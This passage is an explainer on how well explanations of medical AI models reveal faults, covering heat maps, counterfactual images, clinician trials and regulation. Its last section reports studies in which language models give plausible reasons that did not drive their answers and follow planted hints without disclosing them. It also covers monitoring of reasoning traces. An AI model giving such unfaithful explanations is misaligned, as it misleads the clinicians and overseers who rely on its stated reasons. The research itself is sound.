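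*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the negative conclusion. It proposes another way to compare explanations from spurious and normal models, and argues that some explanation methods may be effective even when the shortcut is unknown. That could help developers choose a method, but a clinician would still have to notice and recognise the shortcut.

Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. One, a concept method, measures how strongly a class depends on an idea that the user defines with example images. When the researchers supplied examples, it detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only parts of the hand, such as the wrist, spurious and normal models had similar scores. The other method lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. It can reveal the tag if the user starts with a tagged image and notices that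 the top results have tags too. Both methods work better when the user already suspects a particular shortcut.

The researchers also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Half were told that the model might rely on spurious signals. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The table gives the median ratings of the spurious model.

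| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had both a warning and the concept scores tended to reject the model. Explanations made the others more cautious, with a median rating of 3 instead of 4, but a 3 is not a rejection. Unwarned participants who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3, so their caution did not depend on the fault. These participants were judging dogs, and the researchers had not recruited them as clinicians. A later trial showed clinicians heat maps from deliberately biased models. A radiologist might recognise a stray hospital tag at once, but probably not a slight blur.

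### Pairs of generated images

Heat maps are particularly unhelpful for images of skin. A dermatologist looks at a mole's colours and the pattern of its pigment, which occupy the same place, so a map that highlights the mole doesn't show which of these the model used. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, make a similar point about medical images generally, where the relevant information often lies in texture and structure. They propose showing people an altered version of the image that the classifier would label differently.

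DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used such images to examine five skin-cancer classifiers, including two smartphone apps. The published version of the study is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). Each classifier had to separate melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless marks that resemble it. The method has three steps:

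1. A second network learns to make two altered copies of a photograph, one that the classifier rates as benign and one that it rates as malignant. Its training favours copies that look realistic, stay close to the original and differ only in ways that move the classifier's output.
2. The researchers discard pairs that fail to produce the intended ratings, or that contain obvious flaws.
3. Two dermatologists, working independently and without knowing which copy is which, choose the one that looks more like melanoma and name the differences between them.

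The dermatologists examined thousands of images. Darker pigment was the most common difference for every classifier. It pushed the rating towards melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist, except when the researchers tested a classifier trained only on ordinary photographs on images from a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. The classifiers also responded to features that may be irrelevant, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

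A visible change is easier to judge than a heat map because the dermatologist can see what changed and in which direction. If the copy rated malignant has a darker mole, she can compare that with her own knowledge. The pair also shows how one patient's rating would change if the image were different, and if darker moles get higher ratings in most pairs, she can try that rule on the next patient. The study did not test whether dermatologists could use such a rule, because asking which copy looked more like melanoma measured only whether they agreed with the classifier.

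The second network may change two or more features together, so the reader has to trust that training removed every change the classifier ignores. DeGrave and colleagues also point out that how often the dermatologists reported a feature is only a rough guide to its importance. The frequency depends on how many photographs the feature applies to, which changes the second network tends to make, and what the dermatologists can see, since they could miss a subtle change that has a large effect.

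Some features may have no medical name. Networks can infer a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, and race from an X-ray, and researchers have not fully explained how. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* applies a similar method to classifiers with such surprising abilities. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) later brought generated images to pathology, using diffusion models, a newer type of image generator.

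A clinician who can name the feature a model uses may still not know whether it is a shortcut. Brown spots on the surrounding skin can indicate sun damage, which raises the risk of skin cancer. They would be a poor clue if they appeared in the training data mainly because one clinic photographed older patients. A dermatologist can see the spots, but she needs to know how the photographs were collected to tell which is the case.

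### Reviewing groups of images

According to DeGrave, teams that built covid-19 models typically published between one and three heat maps as part of their evaluation. A shortcut that affects one image in twenty would probably not appear in such a small sample. Software can instead compute explanations for every image in a dataset, then group similar ones or pick out outliers. An expert reviews a group of images that share an unusual explanation.

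*Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea with a procedure called Reveal2Revise. In one of its examples, a well-known set of skin photographs shows sticking plasters mostly beside harmless marks, so a model can learn that a plaster means no cancer. A doctor who sees one heat map that highlights a plaster may dismiss it as an oddity, but would find it much harder to dismiss fifty such maps seen together.

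Once an expert has confirmed a group, the software looks for more images like it. Inside the network, each image becomes a list of numbers called activations. The software finds a direction, h, that separates the activations of images with a plaster from those without, and scores every other image:

bias score = h₁a₁ + h₂a₂ + … + hₘaₘ

Here a₁ to aₘ are the image's activations. Suppose there are three activations and h is (0.8, 0, 0.6). An image with activations (5, 2, 5) scores 7, and one with (1, 6, 1) scores 1.4, so the first is more likely to contain a plaster. People check the highest-scoring images, correct the labels, and let the software recalculate the direction. The developers can then use the labelled images to make the model rely less on plasters, and test it again.

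Pahde and colleagues applied the procedure to skin photographs, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart tracings. They report that it found and reduced shortcuts in several kinds of network. They had planted some of these shortcuts themselves, so they knew what a correct result looked like. When nobody has labelled the shortcut, software can still suggest directions, but a person has to work out what each one represents, and the shortcut's direction may not be among them.

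Correcting a model is risky because a direction can mix a shortcut with real medical information. Pahde and colleagues give the example of natural differences in skin tone and colour patterns that indicate a lesion. Weakening the model's response to one could weaken its response to the other. A search for unusual explanations is probably least useful when the clue is in almost every image, as clues to the hospital were in the pneumonia study.

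### Validation or explanation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current methods can't reliably explain a decision about a single patient. A doctor who sees a heat map over the lung has to guess what the model found there, and will tend to assume that it found what she would have looked for. The explanation may then seem plausible to her even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend testing models thoroughly within and outside the hospital as a more direct way to show that they are safe, and warn against requiring explanations for clinical use.

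A year earlier, DeGrave and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in their covid-19 study, that explanation methods should be a prerequisite for clinical use. The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because Ghassemi and colleagues mainly object to explaining single decisions to doctors, and accept that explanations can help developers examine a model as a whole. DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps to examine their models across many images, and then checked what they found with experiments. Neither position supports giving a doctor one heat map as a reason to trust one diagnosis.

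There are strong reasons to validate a model, but hospitals can't assume that someone has done it. Kelly and colleagues cite a review in which only 6% of 516 studies of AI for diagnostic images tested the model on outside data. They regard randomised trials as the best evidence, because even an accurate model may not help patients. In one trial, software that interpreted babies' heart tracings during labour did not improve outcomes for mothers or babies.

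Validation also depends on choosing the right patients. A test at ten more hospitals could miss the chest-drain shortcut if most of the patients with a collapsed lung already had drains. A test on X-rays taken before treatment would catch it, but someone has to think of running that test. They might think of it after seeing heat maps repeatedly highlight the drain, or a doctor who knows when drains are inserted might suggest it.

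## When clinicians read explanations while treating patients

A doctor on the ward sees a single explanation, for the patient she is treating, and may have only a minute to read it. Unlike a committee that reviews the model in advance, she has to decide whether to follow one piece of advice, and she can examine the patient.

### What the law expects of clinicians

In the United States, software that helps professionals diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, which puts it under the oversight of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets all four of these criteria:

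1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from monitoring equipment, such as heart tracings.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

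The fourth criterion makes a clinician's ability to review the advice a reason for lighter regulation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that replaced a version issued three weeks earlier, recommends that developers give clinicians four kinds of information:

- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
- what data it needs, and how to obtain them
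- how the developers built and tested it, in plain language, including which patients the data came from and how well it performed
- relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected values

The recommendations apply to software of any complexity, including proprietary software. The law firm Covington, commenting on the earlier January version in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), says the FDA kept its 2022 recommendations on this criterion and put more emphasis on usability.

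Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the agency thinks professionals are unlikely to have time to review the advice. The agency also warns that urgency increases automation bias. It does not intend to enforce the device rules for a program that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from blood pressure, smoking and a few other facts, but it would still regulate the same program as a device if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours. The invented hospital's tree, which predicts decline within two days, would probably be a device too, even though a clinician can work through it in seconds.

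Most of the recommended information describes the software as a whole. A doctor treating a 90-year-old would find it useful to know that the training data included nobody over 80. But this kind of information would not have exposed the asthma pattern, because a description of the pneumonia records would have mentioned thousands of patients and good results on held-out cases. The FDA guidance also says clinicians will find it helpful to see how the software applied its logic to their patient. It says developers may sometimes need to test usability, but Hase and Bansal found that users can rate an explanation highly without clearly getting better at predicting the model.

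The European Union's AI Act also gives the user a safety role. Article 14 will require developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stay aware of automation bias.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes four steps by which explanations are supposed to protect people from unsafe advice. A clinician receives the advice, sees an explanation, notices that it is deficient or fails to justify the advice, and rejects the advice. The paper cites an experiment with non-clinicians in which the last step may have failed. Advice influenced participants more when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Participants may have taken the mere presence of an explanation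 as a sign of good advice.

Several trials have tested whether clinicians can check a model by reading its explanation. Most involved medical images or urgent decisions, so their software would not qualify for the American exemption. They test the reasoning behind the fourth criterion, but not the products that rely on it.

### A trial with deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomised trial in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. The university's own account, Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer work properly. For each patient, they judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or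 chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways.

According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians saw explanations with the model's predictions and 231 saw only the predictions. Each explanation was a heat map of the chest X-ray. Everyone assessed nine patients: two without a model, six with one, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, explains that the model was standard for three of the six patients and biased for the other three. The researchers had trained the biased models to make a particular mistake, such as giving a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

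| What the clinicians saw | Change from baseline (percentage points) | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No model | – | 73% |
| Standard model | +2.9 | 76% |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | 77% |
| Biased model | −11.3 | 62% |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | 64% |

McKnight's Senior Living, which carried a news-agency report of the trial, gives the figure for the biased model with heat maps and says the improvement over the biased model alone was not statistically significant.

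The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, almost four times as much as the standard model raised it. If clinicians could tell from the heat maps which predictions to distrust, the heat maps should have helped most with the biased models. With those models, accuracy was 2.2 points higher when clinicians saw heat maps, which is about a fifth of the loss and may be due to chance. With the standard model, accuracy was 1.5 points higher with heat maps, a similar difference.

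These figures allow a rough estimate of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. Suppose a model behaves like the standard one for most patients and like a biased one for the rest, and clinicians respond as they did in the trial. Without heat maps, the model would lower their average accuracy if more than 20% of its predictions were biased (2.9 / 14.2). With heat maps, the limit would be about 33% (4.4 / 13.5). The true difference between these limits could be much smaller, because the effect of the heat maps is so uncertain. A model below either limit could still harm some patients. If 10% of the hospital's patients were over 80 and the model was biased only against them, it would still raise average accuracy while making their diagnoses worse.

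### Why the heat maps did not protect clinicians

Some of the heat maps highlighted plainly irrelevant information. For patients over 80, they highlighted areas of low bone density, which the model could use to recognise old age. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that bone density is of little use in diagnosing pneumonia, and work out that the model was using it to estimate age. She then had to ignore the model's pneumonia score and return to her own judgment. If she missed any of these steps, she might have learned only that the model had used information from the chest.

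Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that models could be systematically biased, so many were not looking for such a fault. The researchers suggested that clinicians might need more training with the explanations, and that text might work better than images.

Clinicians could use a sentence such as "this model rates anyone over 80 as likely to have pneumonia" more easily than a patch of colour over the ribs, and they could predict from it how the model would rate the next elderly patient. But somebody has to discover the fault before writing that sentence, and a developer who has discovered it should correct the model instead of asking every doctor to allow for it.

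Training might help clinicians recognise an irrelevant area, but it could also lead them to reject good advice. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, heat maps highlighted a hospital tag even when the model ignored it, so a clinician who distrusted every prediction with a strange heat map would discard some sound ones. Clinicians also see only a few cases at a time, whereas a committee could review the heat maps of many patients over 80 together.

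The trial used written cases, so the clinicians could not examine the patients or order another test. On a ward, they might discover a wrong diagnosis when a treatment failed. They would also have less time for each heat map and more interruptions, so it is unclear whether explanations would protect patients better or worse in practice.

### Where intensive-care doctors looked

Nagendran and colleagues studied how doctors use explanations at the bedside by putting 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin as the patient. Each doctor assessed six cases of sepsis. After examining the mannequin and reading the chart, they chose the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed an AI recommendation, and the doctors could change their doses.

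The AI system was fictitious. For four of the patients its recommendation was safe, and for the other two it was a dangerous overdose or underdose. Each recommendation came with four explanations on the same screen:

- a sentence on how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives
- the predicted effect of the change in dose on the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five features that contributed most to the recommendation
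- the three past cases that had most influenced the system

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses that counted fixations, which are moments when the eyes rest on one place. They fixated on the screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, a statistically significant difference. They fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, which was not a significant difference. The researchers attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself.

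The study provides no evidence that doctors relied more on explanations when the advice was unsafe, but it does not rule this out. If 94 and 75 are averages for each explanation, as they appear to be, the four explanations together received 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or about 30%. The researchers acknowledge that they had too few doctors to detect a difference in attention to the explanations.

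Paying more attention to the explanations might not have helped much, because the explanations for each patient were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The unsafe doses were also deliberately extreme, and a doctor who can see that a dose is dangerous doesn't need to read why the system chose it. Explanations would matter more for a borderline dose, where the doctor's own knowledge doesn't settle the question.

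The researchers measured how far the advice moved each doctor with this formula:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

If a doctor first chose 100 ml of fluid an hour, the system recommended 500 and the doctor settled on 200, the influence would be 100/400, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The number of fixations was not strongly related to influence. The doctors' final noradrenaline doses differed much more from the unsafe recommendations than from the safe ones (0.30 against 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute), so they seem to have rejected the dangerous doses of this drug.

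Afterwards, the doctors gave the explanations an average of 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but the past cases only 1.4. These ratings did not match how much the doctors had looked at each explanation. This mismatch is limited evidence against self-reports, since a doctor can take in a chart of five features at a glance but needs longer to read three past cases. An earlier experiment by the same group, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, provides more direct evidence. Doctors chose doses with no advice, with information about what other doctors had done, with an AI recommendation, or with a recommendation and an explanation. Their ratings of the explanations' usefulness were a poor guide to how they prescribed.

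### Different effects on different clinicians

Averages can also hide the fact that explanations help some clinicians and harm others. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a 2025 Oxford study by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated foetal age from ultrasound images. They assessed 65 images in each of three stages, first with the images alone, then with the model's estimates added, and finally with explanations as well.

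The explanations compared parts of each scan with parts of scans from the training data, much as a clinician might think that a foetus looks like one she has seen at 30 weeks. These comparisons give her more information than an ordinary heat map.

| | Images only | With the model's estimate | With explanations too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
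| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimates clearly improved accuracy. The further improvement with explanations was not statistically significant, and some of it could have come from practice, because everyone went through the stages in the same order. Confidence rose by a statistically significant but tiny amount.

Individual responses varied much more. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with the model every time in both stages. Some participants made larger errors with explanations than without them.

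In the Oxford study, participants who said that the explanations had helped them tended to be the ones whose errors had fallen (the correlation was −0.74). This does not necessarily contradict the eye-tracking study, which compared ratings with attention, not accuracy, and found that they did not match. Age, experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, but with ten participants the study could have detected only very strong predictors. A hospital might therefore have to let clinicians try the explanations and measure the results before deciding who should see them.

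The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying it. Lower errors are therefore not evidence that they had learned when to trust it. To measure this, Nicolson and colleagues counted a response as appropriate reliance if the participant relied on the model when its estimate was better than their own, or did not rely on it when its estimate was worse. The share of appropriate responses was 65.8% with the model's estimates alone and 69.2% with explanations, and the difference was not significant. These shares also need a baseline, because a clinician who copied the model every time would score 75% if the model were better on 75% of the images.

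The explanations did not increase trust in the model, and participants became less comfortable with using machine learning for this task in their own practice. Their average comfort rating, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 4.3 to 3.5 by the end of the study. The researchers suspect that the explanations did not match how some participants estimated age. The task was also unfamiliar, since sonographers normally measure a foetus rather than judge its age by eye. Clinicians might rely less on a model for work they have trained to do.

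### When explanations help

Experienced specialists may gain little from a heat map when they already have the model's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was about seven correct answers out of 875 and was not statistically significant.

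People with less experience of the task may benefit more from explanations. Nicolson and colleagues cite research on chest X-rays in which explanations helped non-specialists but did not significantly improve specialists' performance. A heat map can show a less experienced reader where to look for an abnormality she might otherwise miss, which helps her read the X-ray but may not help her check the model.

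Explanations can also raise accuracy by persuading people to follow good advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its participants saw only cases in which the advice was correct. Anything that made them more likely to follow that advice would have improved their answers, even if they learned nothing about the model from it.

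Suppose a doctor is right for 70% of patients when she works alone. With a model, she follows its advice half the time and uses her own judgment for the rest. Adding explanations makes her follow the advice 70% of the time, whether or not the advice is correct.

| | Follows 50% of advice | Follows 70% of advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is correct | 85% | 91% | +6 points |
| Advice is wrong | 35% | 21% | −14 points |

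If the model is right for 90% of patients, the explanation raises her overall accuracy from 80% to 84%. A trial that reported only this average would make the explanation look like a success, even though it had made her worse at catching the model's mistakes. Missing more mistakes might be acceptable if they were minor and scattered, but it would be dangerous if they all affected the same group of patients, such as people with asthma.

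In an experiment on choosing antidepressants, cited by both the Oxford and eye-tracking researchers, explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations. The Oxford team adds that explanations of incorrect predictions could make treatment decisions worse. In the Michigan trial, however, clinicians using biased models were slightly more accurate with heat maps than without, so there is no sign that those heat maps made bad advice more persuasive.

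Researchers can test whether clinicians respond to the content of an explanation by replacing it with a false one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a 2026 study, tried this in ten cases. The researchers shuffled the features and their contributions, and experts checked that none of the results described a plausible but rare situation. The doctors did not know that the explanations were false. If doctors in such a test become as confident with false explanations as with real ones, their added confidence does not depend on the content of the explanations.

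Giving doctors false explanations of good advice does not test whether a real explanation helps them reject bad advice. Nagendran and colleagues suggest a design with six groups, combining safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none. If explanations work as a safety check, a good one should make people more likely to reject unsafe advice without making them much more likely to reject safe advice, and it should do this better than a poor one.

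### Facts that a clinician can check at the bedside

A clinician may find it more useful to see the data that went into a prediction than to read how the model processed them. The American guidance recommends pointing out missing or unexpected values, which she can often check in seconds. In the Boston intensive-care unit, for example, a doctor who saw the lowest possible coma score for a patient with a breathing tube could have recognised the coding problem immediately.

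Similarly, if the screen showed "not measured, average used" next to the oxygen ratio, she could order the test or give the prediction less weight without understanding the model. The trials with heat maps did not test this kind of information, so its benefit is still uncertain. Clinicians could learn to ignore such notices if they appeared with every prediction. The notices would also not help with the asthma pattern, because the patient's asthma was recorded correctly.

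## Explanations written by language models

After the Michigan trial, the researchers suggested that written explanations might work better than heat maps. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can recommend a drug from a patient's notes and add a paragraph of medical reasons that reads like a letter from a colleague.

The reasons a language model gives are harder to verify than a curve or a decision tree. The model has billions of adjustable numbers, so nobody can follow its calculation step by step, and many companies keep the numbers secret. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) explains that this size and secrecy make heat maps and similar methods nearly impossible to use on language models. The model also writes both the recommendation and the reasons for it. Medical writing is full of good reasons for good decisions, so a model trained on it can produce a sensible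 reason for almost any defensible answer, whether or not that reason affected the answer.

### Predicting the answer to a related question

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) adapts counterfactual simulation to written explanations. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and infers how the model would answer related questions. The tester then asks the model those questions. The explanation is counterfactually simulatable to the extent that the reader's inferences match the model's answers.

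In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. This explanation is reasonable, but it would mislead a reader about how GPT-4 answers a related question. The reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find too, but it gave the opposite answer.

Suppose a hospital's language model recommends paracetamol for a woman with knee pain. According to its explanation, ibuprofen would normally be the better choice, but her kidney function is too low for it. Her eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, is 28, and a healthy value is about 90 or more. A tester changes the question in five ways and asks the model again.

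| Change | Reader's inference | Model's new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Her eGFR is 95 | Ibuprofen | Paracetamol |
| Her eGFR is 20 | Paracetamol | Paracetamol |
| The pain is in her hip | Paracetamol | Paracetamol |
| The alternative is naproxen, a drug similar to ibuprofen | Paracetamol | Paracetamol |
| She needs an antibiotic | Cannot tell | Not counted |

Chen and colleagues use two measures:

precision = inferences that hold / all inferences

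generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions the reader could answer

Precision is 3/4, or 75%. The failed inference matters most because it is the only case in which the answer should have changed. The model still avoids ibuprofen when the kidneys are healthy, so the explanation was wrong about the reason for the choice. The real cause might be an old note in the record that recommends paracetamol.

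Generality measures how varied the questions are, and equals one minus their average similarity. One way to calculate the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the number of different words in the two combined. If the four questions above have an average similarity of 0.8, generality is 0.2. An explanation that no patient with an eGFR below 30 should take drugs that harm the kidneys would also apply to questions about other patients and drugs. If those questions had an average similarity of 0.3, generality would be 0.7.

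Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two non-medical tasks. Precision was between 77% and 84% on yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, where online workers made the inferences, and between 85% and 93% on choosing which of two replies people would prefer, where GPT-4 made them. Precision was about the same whether the model wrote its reasoning before the answer (a chain of thought) or after it. More general explanations were no more precise. To check the method, the researchers had the models justify answers they had not given, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

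People also rated how factually correct and coherent each explanation was. These plausibility ratings were almost unrelated to precision, with a correlation of 0.012 by one method and 0.021 by another. The raters agreed with one another to some extent, with their scores correlating at about 0.38, but the explanations they rated as more plausible were hardly any better for predicting the model.

Precision, like a raw simulation score, can be high even when the explanation doesn't help the reader. In the paracetamol example, a reader who ignored the explanation and assumed the model would always repeat its answer would have been right all four times. Later studies therefore compare readers' accuracy with and without the explanation.

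### Changing the facts and comparing the reasons

Researchers can also test an explanation without a reader, by changing the input and checking whether the effect on the answer matches the stated reasons. In an influential early use of this method, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave language models ambiguous questions about two people, with weak evidence that could slightly favour either one. The models' answers could depend on a social stereotype while their explanations cited only the weak evidence.

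In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give a simple example based on that work. GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job and picked the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, the model picked the other applicant, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

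They then developed a score and applied it to 30 questions from MedQA, a collection of questions from medical licensing exams. Each question described a patient. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the separate facts in the question, such as the patient's vital signs, and writes a version of the question without each one.
2. The model under test answers every version 50 times, with explanations.
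3. For each fact, the researchers measure how far removing it shifts the answers, and how often the explanations present it as an influence.
4. They calculate the correlation between the two. A score of 1 means that the explanations cite facts in line with their real effects, and 0 means that there is no relationship.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the answers shift when a fact is removed, and is 0 if removing it makes no difference. If a model chose one drug 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and removing a fact changed this to 50% each, the divergence would be 0.51. A statistical model pools information across questions, because a single question has too few facts for a reliable correlation.

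GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 (90% interval 0.18 to 0.77), GPT-4o 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59). The intervals are wide, so the order of the three models is uncertain.

One question was about the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, insisted that she was fat, and refused fluids and meals. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, at 0.32, but the explanations never mentioned it. They almost always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10. A doctor would probably accept such an explanation, since both facts are relevant to an eating disorder.

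Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when facts are correlated. If a record contains "eGFR 28" and "chronic kidney disease", removing the eGFR value may leave the answer unchanged even though the model relied on the patient's kidney function.

### Removing and editing evidence in medical questions

This problem also affects two studies that removed evidence from MedQA questions. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the part of the question that each step used. Blanking out one quotation at a time changed the answer in only about 10% of cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) ran a similar test with 150 questions on six other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Google's medical model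 MedGemma-27B. Removing a cited concept changed the answer in 23% of cases.

These low figures don't prove that the models ignored the evidence they cited. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model could use all of them and still reach the right answer when one is removed. Bolla and colleagues found that removing a cited concept changed 21% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones. They suspect that the correct answers came from shortcuts, but the questions answered correctly may have contained more clues.

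Overall, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points when the steps were removed. Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing a step improved predictions more often than it harmed them, but they compare the rate of improvement among questions a model first got wrong, of which ChatGPT-5 had only eight, with the rate of harm among those it first got right.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited facts instead of removing them. They reversed a word such as "mild", negated a finding, or changed the patient's age or sex. They then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the new detail and whether its answer changed. Across 11 open models of at most 14 billion parameters, the reasoning did not mention the detail and the answer did not change in 72.9% of cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 26% to 96%.

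Two doctors reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them, so keeping that answer was usually reasonable. An explanation that leaves out a detail with no effect on the answer may still be faithful. An explanation that contradicts the question is more worrying. After the researchers changed "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic", the model Llama-3.1-8B still described the acute form and recommended the same drug.

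Xu and colleagues found stronger evidence by altering the models' written reasoning and having the models continue from it. The alterations typically left accuracy unchanged, so the models could reach their answers without the steps they had written.

### Adding a misleading hint

Adding something to the question gives a clearer result, because the researchers know what they added and can check whether the explanation mentions it. Afolabi and colleagues added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct. Accuracy fell from 92% to 27% for ChatGPT-5, from 86% to 17% for Claude 4.1 Opus, and from 89% to 15% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's mentioned it about half the time, but this didn't prevent Claude from following it.

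A real record can contain the same kind of hint, for example when staff copy a mistaken diagnosis from one note to the next. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) compared two kinds of hint on 8,627 questions: a made-up clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and a bare assertion that the option was correct. They tested GPT-5.4 and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and the much smaller R1-14B. They measured how often the models disclosed the hint on a subset of 1,153 questions.

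| | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after a made-up claim | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Response did not mention the made-up claim | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Response did not mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |
| Chose the wrong option, among responses that did not mention the assertion | 88% | 72% | 61% |

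GPT-5.4 resisted the hints better than the other two models, but when it was given an assertion, its responses usually didn't mention the assertion. An assertion made GPT-5.4 choose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often when it was attributed to an authority, compared with 4 points when it was attributed to the patient. A colleague's mistaken note could therefore be much more dangerous than a patient's mistaken belief.

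These models write a long reasoning trace before the response that the user sees. The traces mentioned the hint 81% to 98% of the time, far more often than the responses did. Linzmayer and Elhadad had another language model look for answers that a hint had corrupted. When told what to look for, it caught 78% of them from an open model's trace and wrongly flagged 5% of sound answers. It caught at most 32% from responses alone. But companies usually withhold the full traces of their most capable models, so a doctor would often have only the response.

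Even a full trace can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. The researchers took 40 traces in which R1-14B reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each trace at various points, attached the first part to the original question without the hint, and had the model finish it 30 times. When the hint was a made-up claim, the model typically had an even chance of choosing the wrong option once it was given about a third of the trace. When the hint was an assertion, this took nearly three-quarters of the trace.

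### Explanations can still help a reader predict the model

An explanation that leaves out one influence may still describe others correctly. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations helped predict the behavior of 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned rows of data into short descriptions and asked each model for a yes-or-no prediction. Three of the seven datasets were medical, covering heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence.

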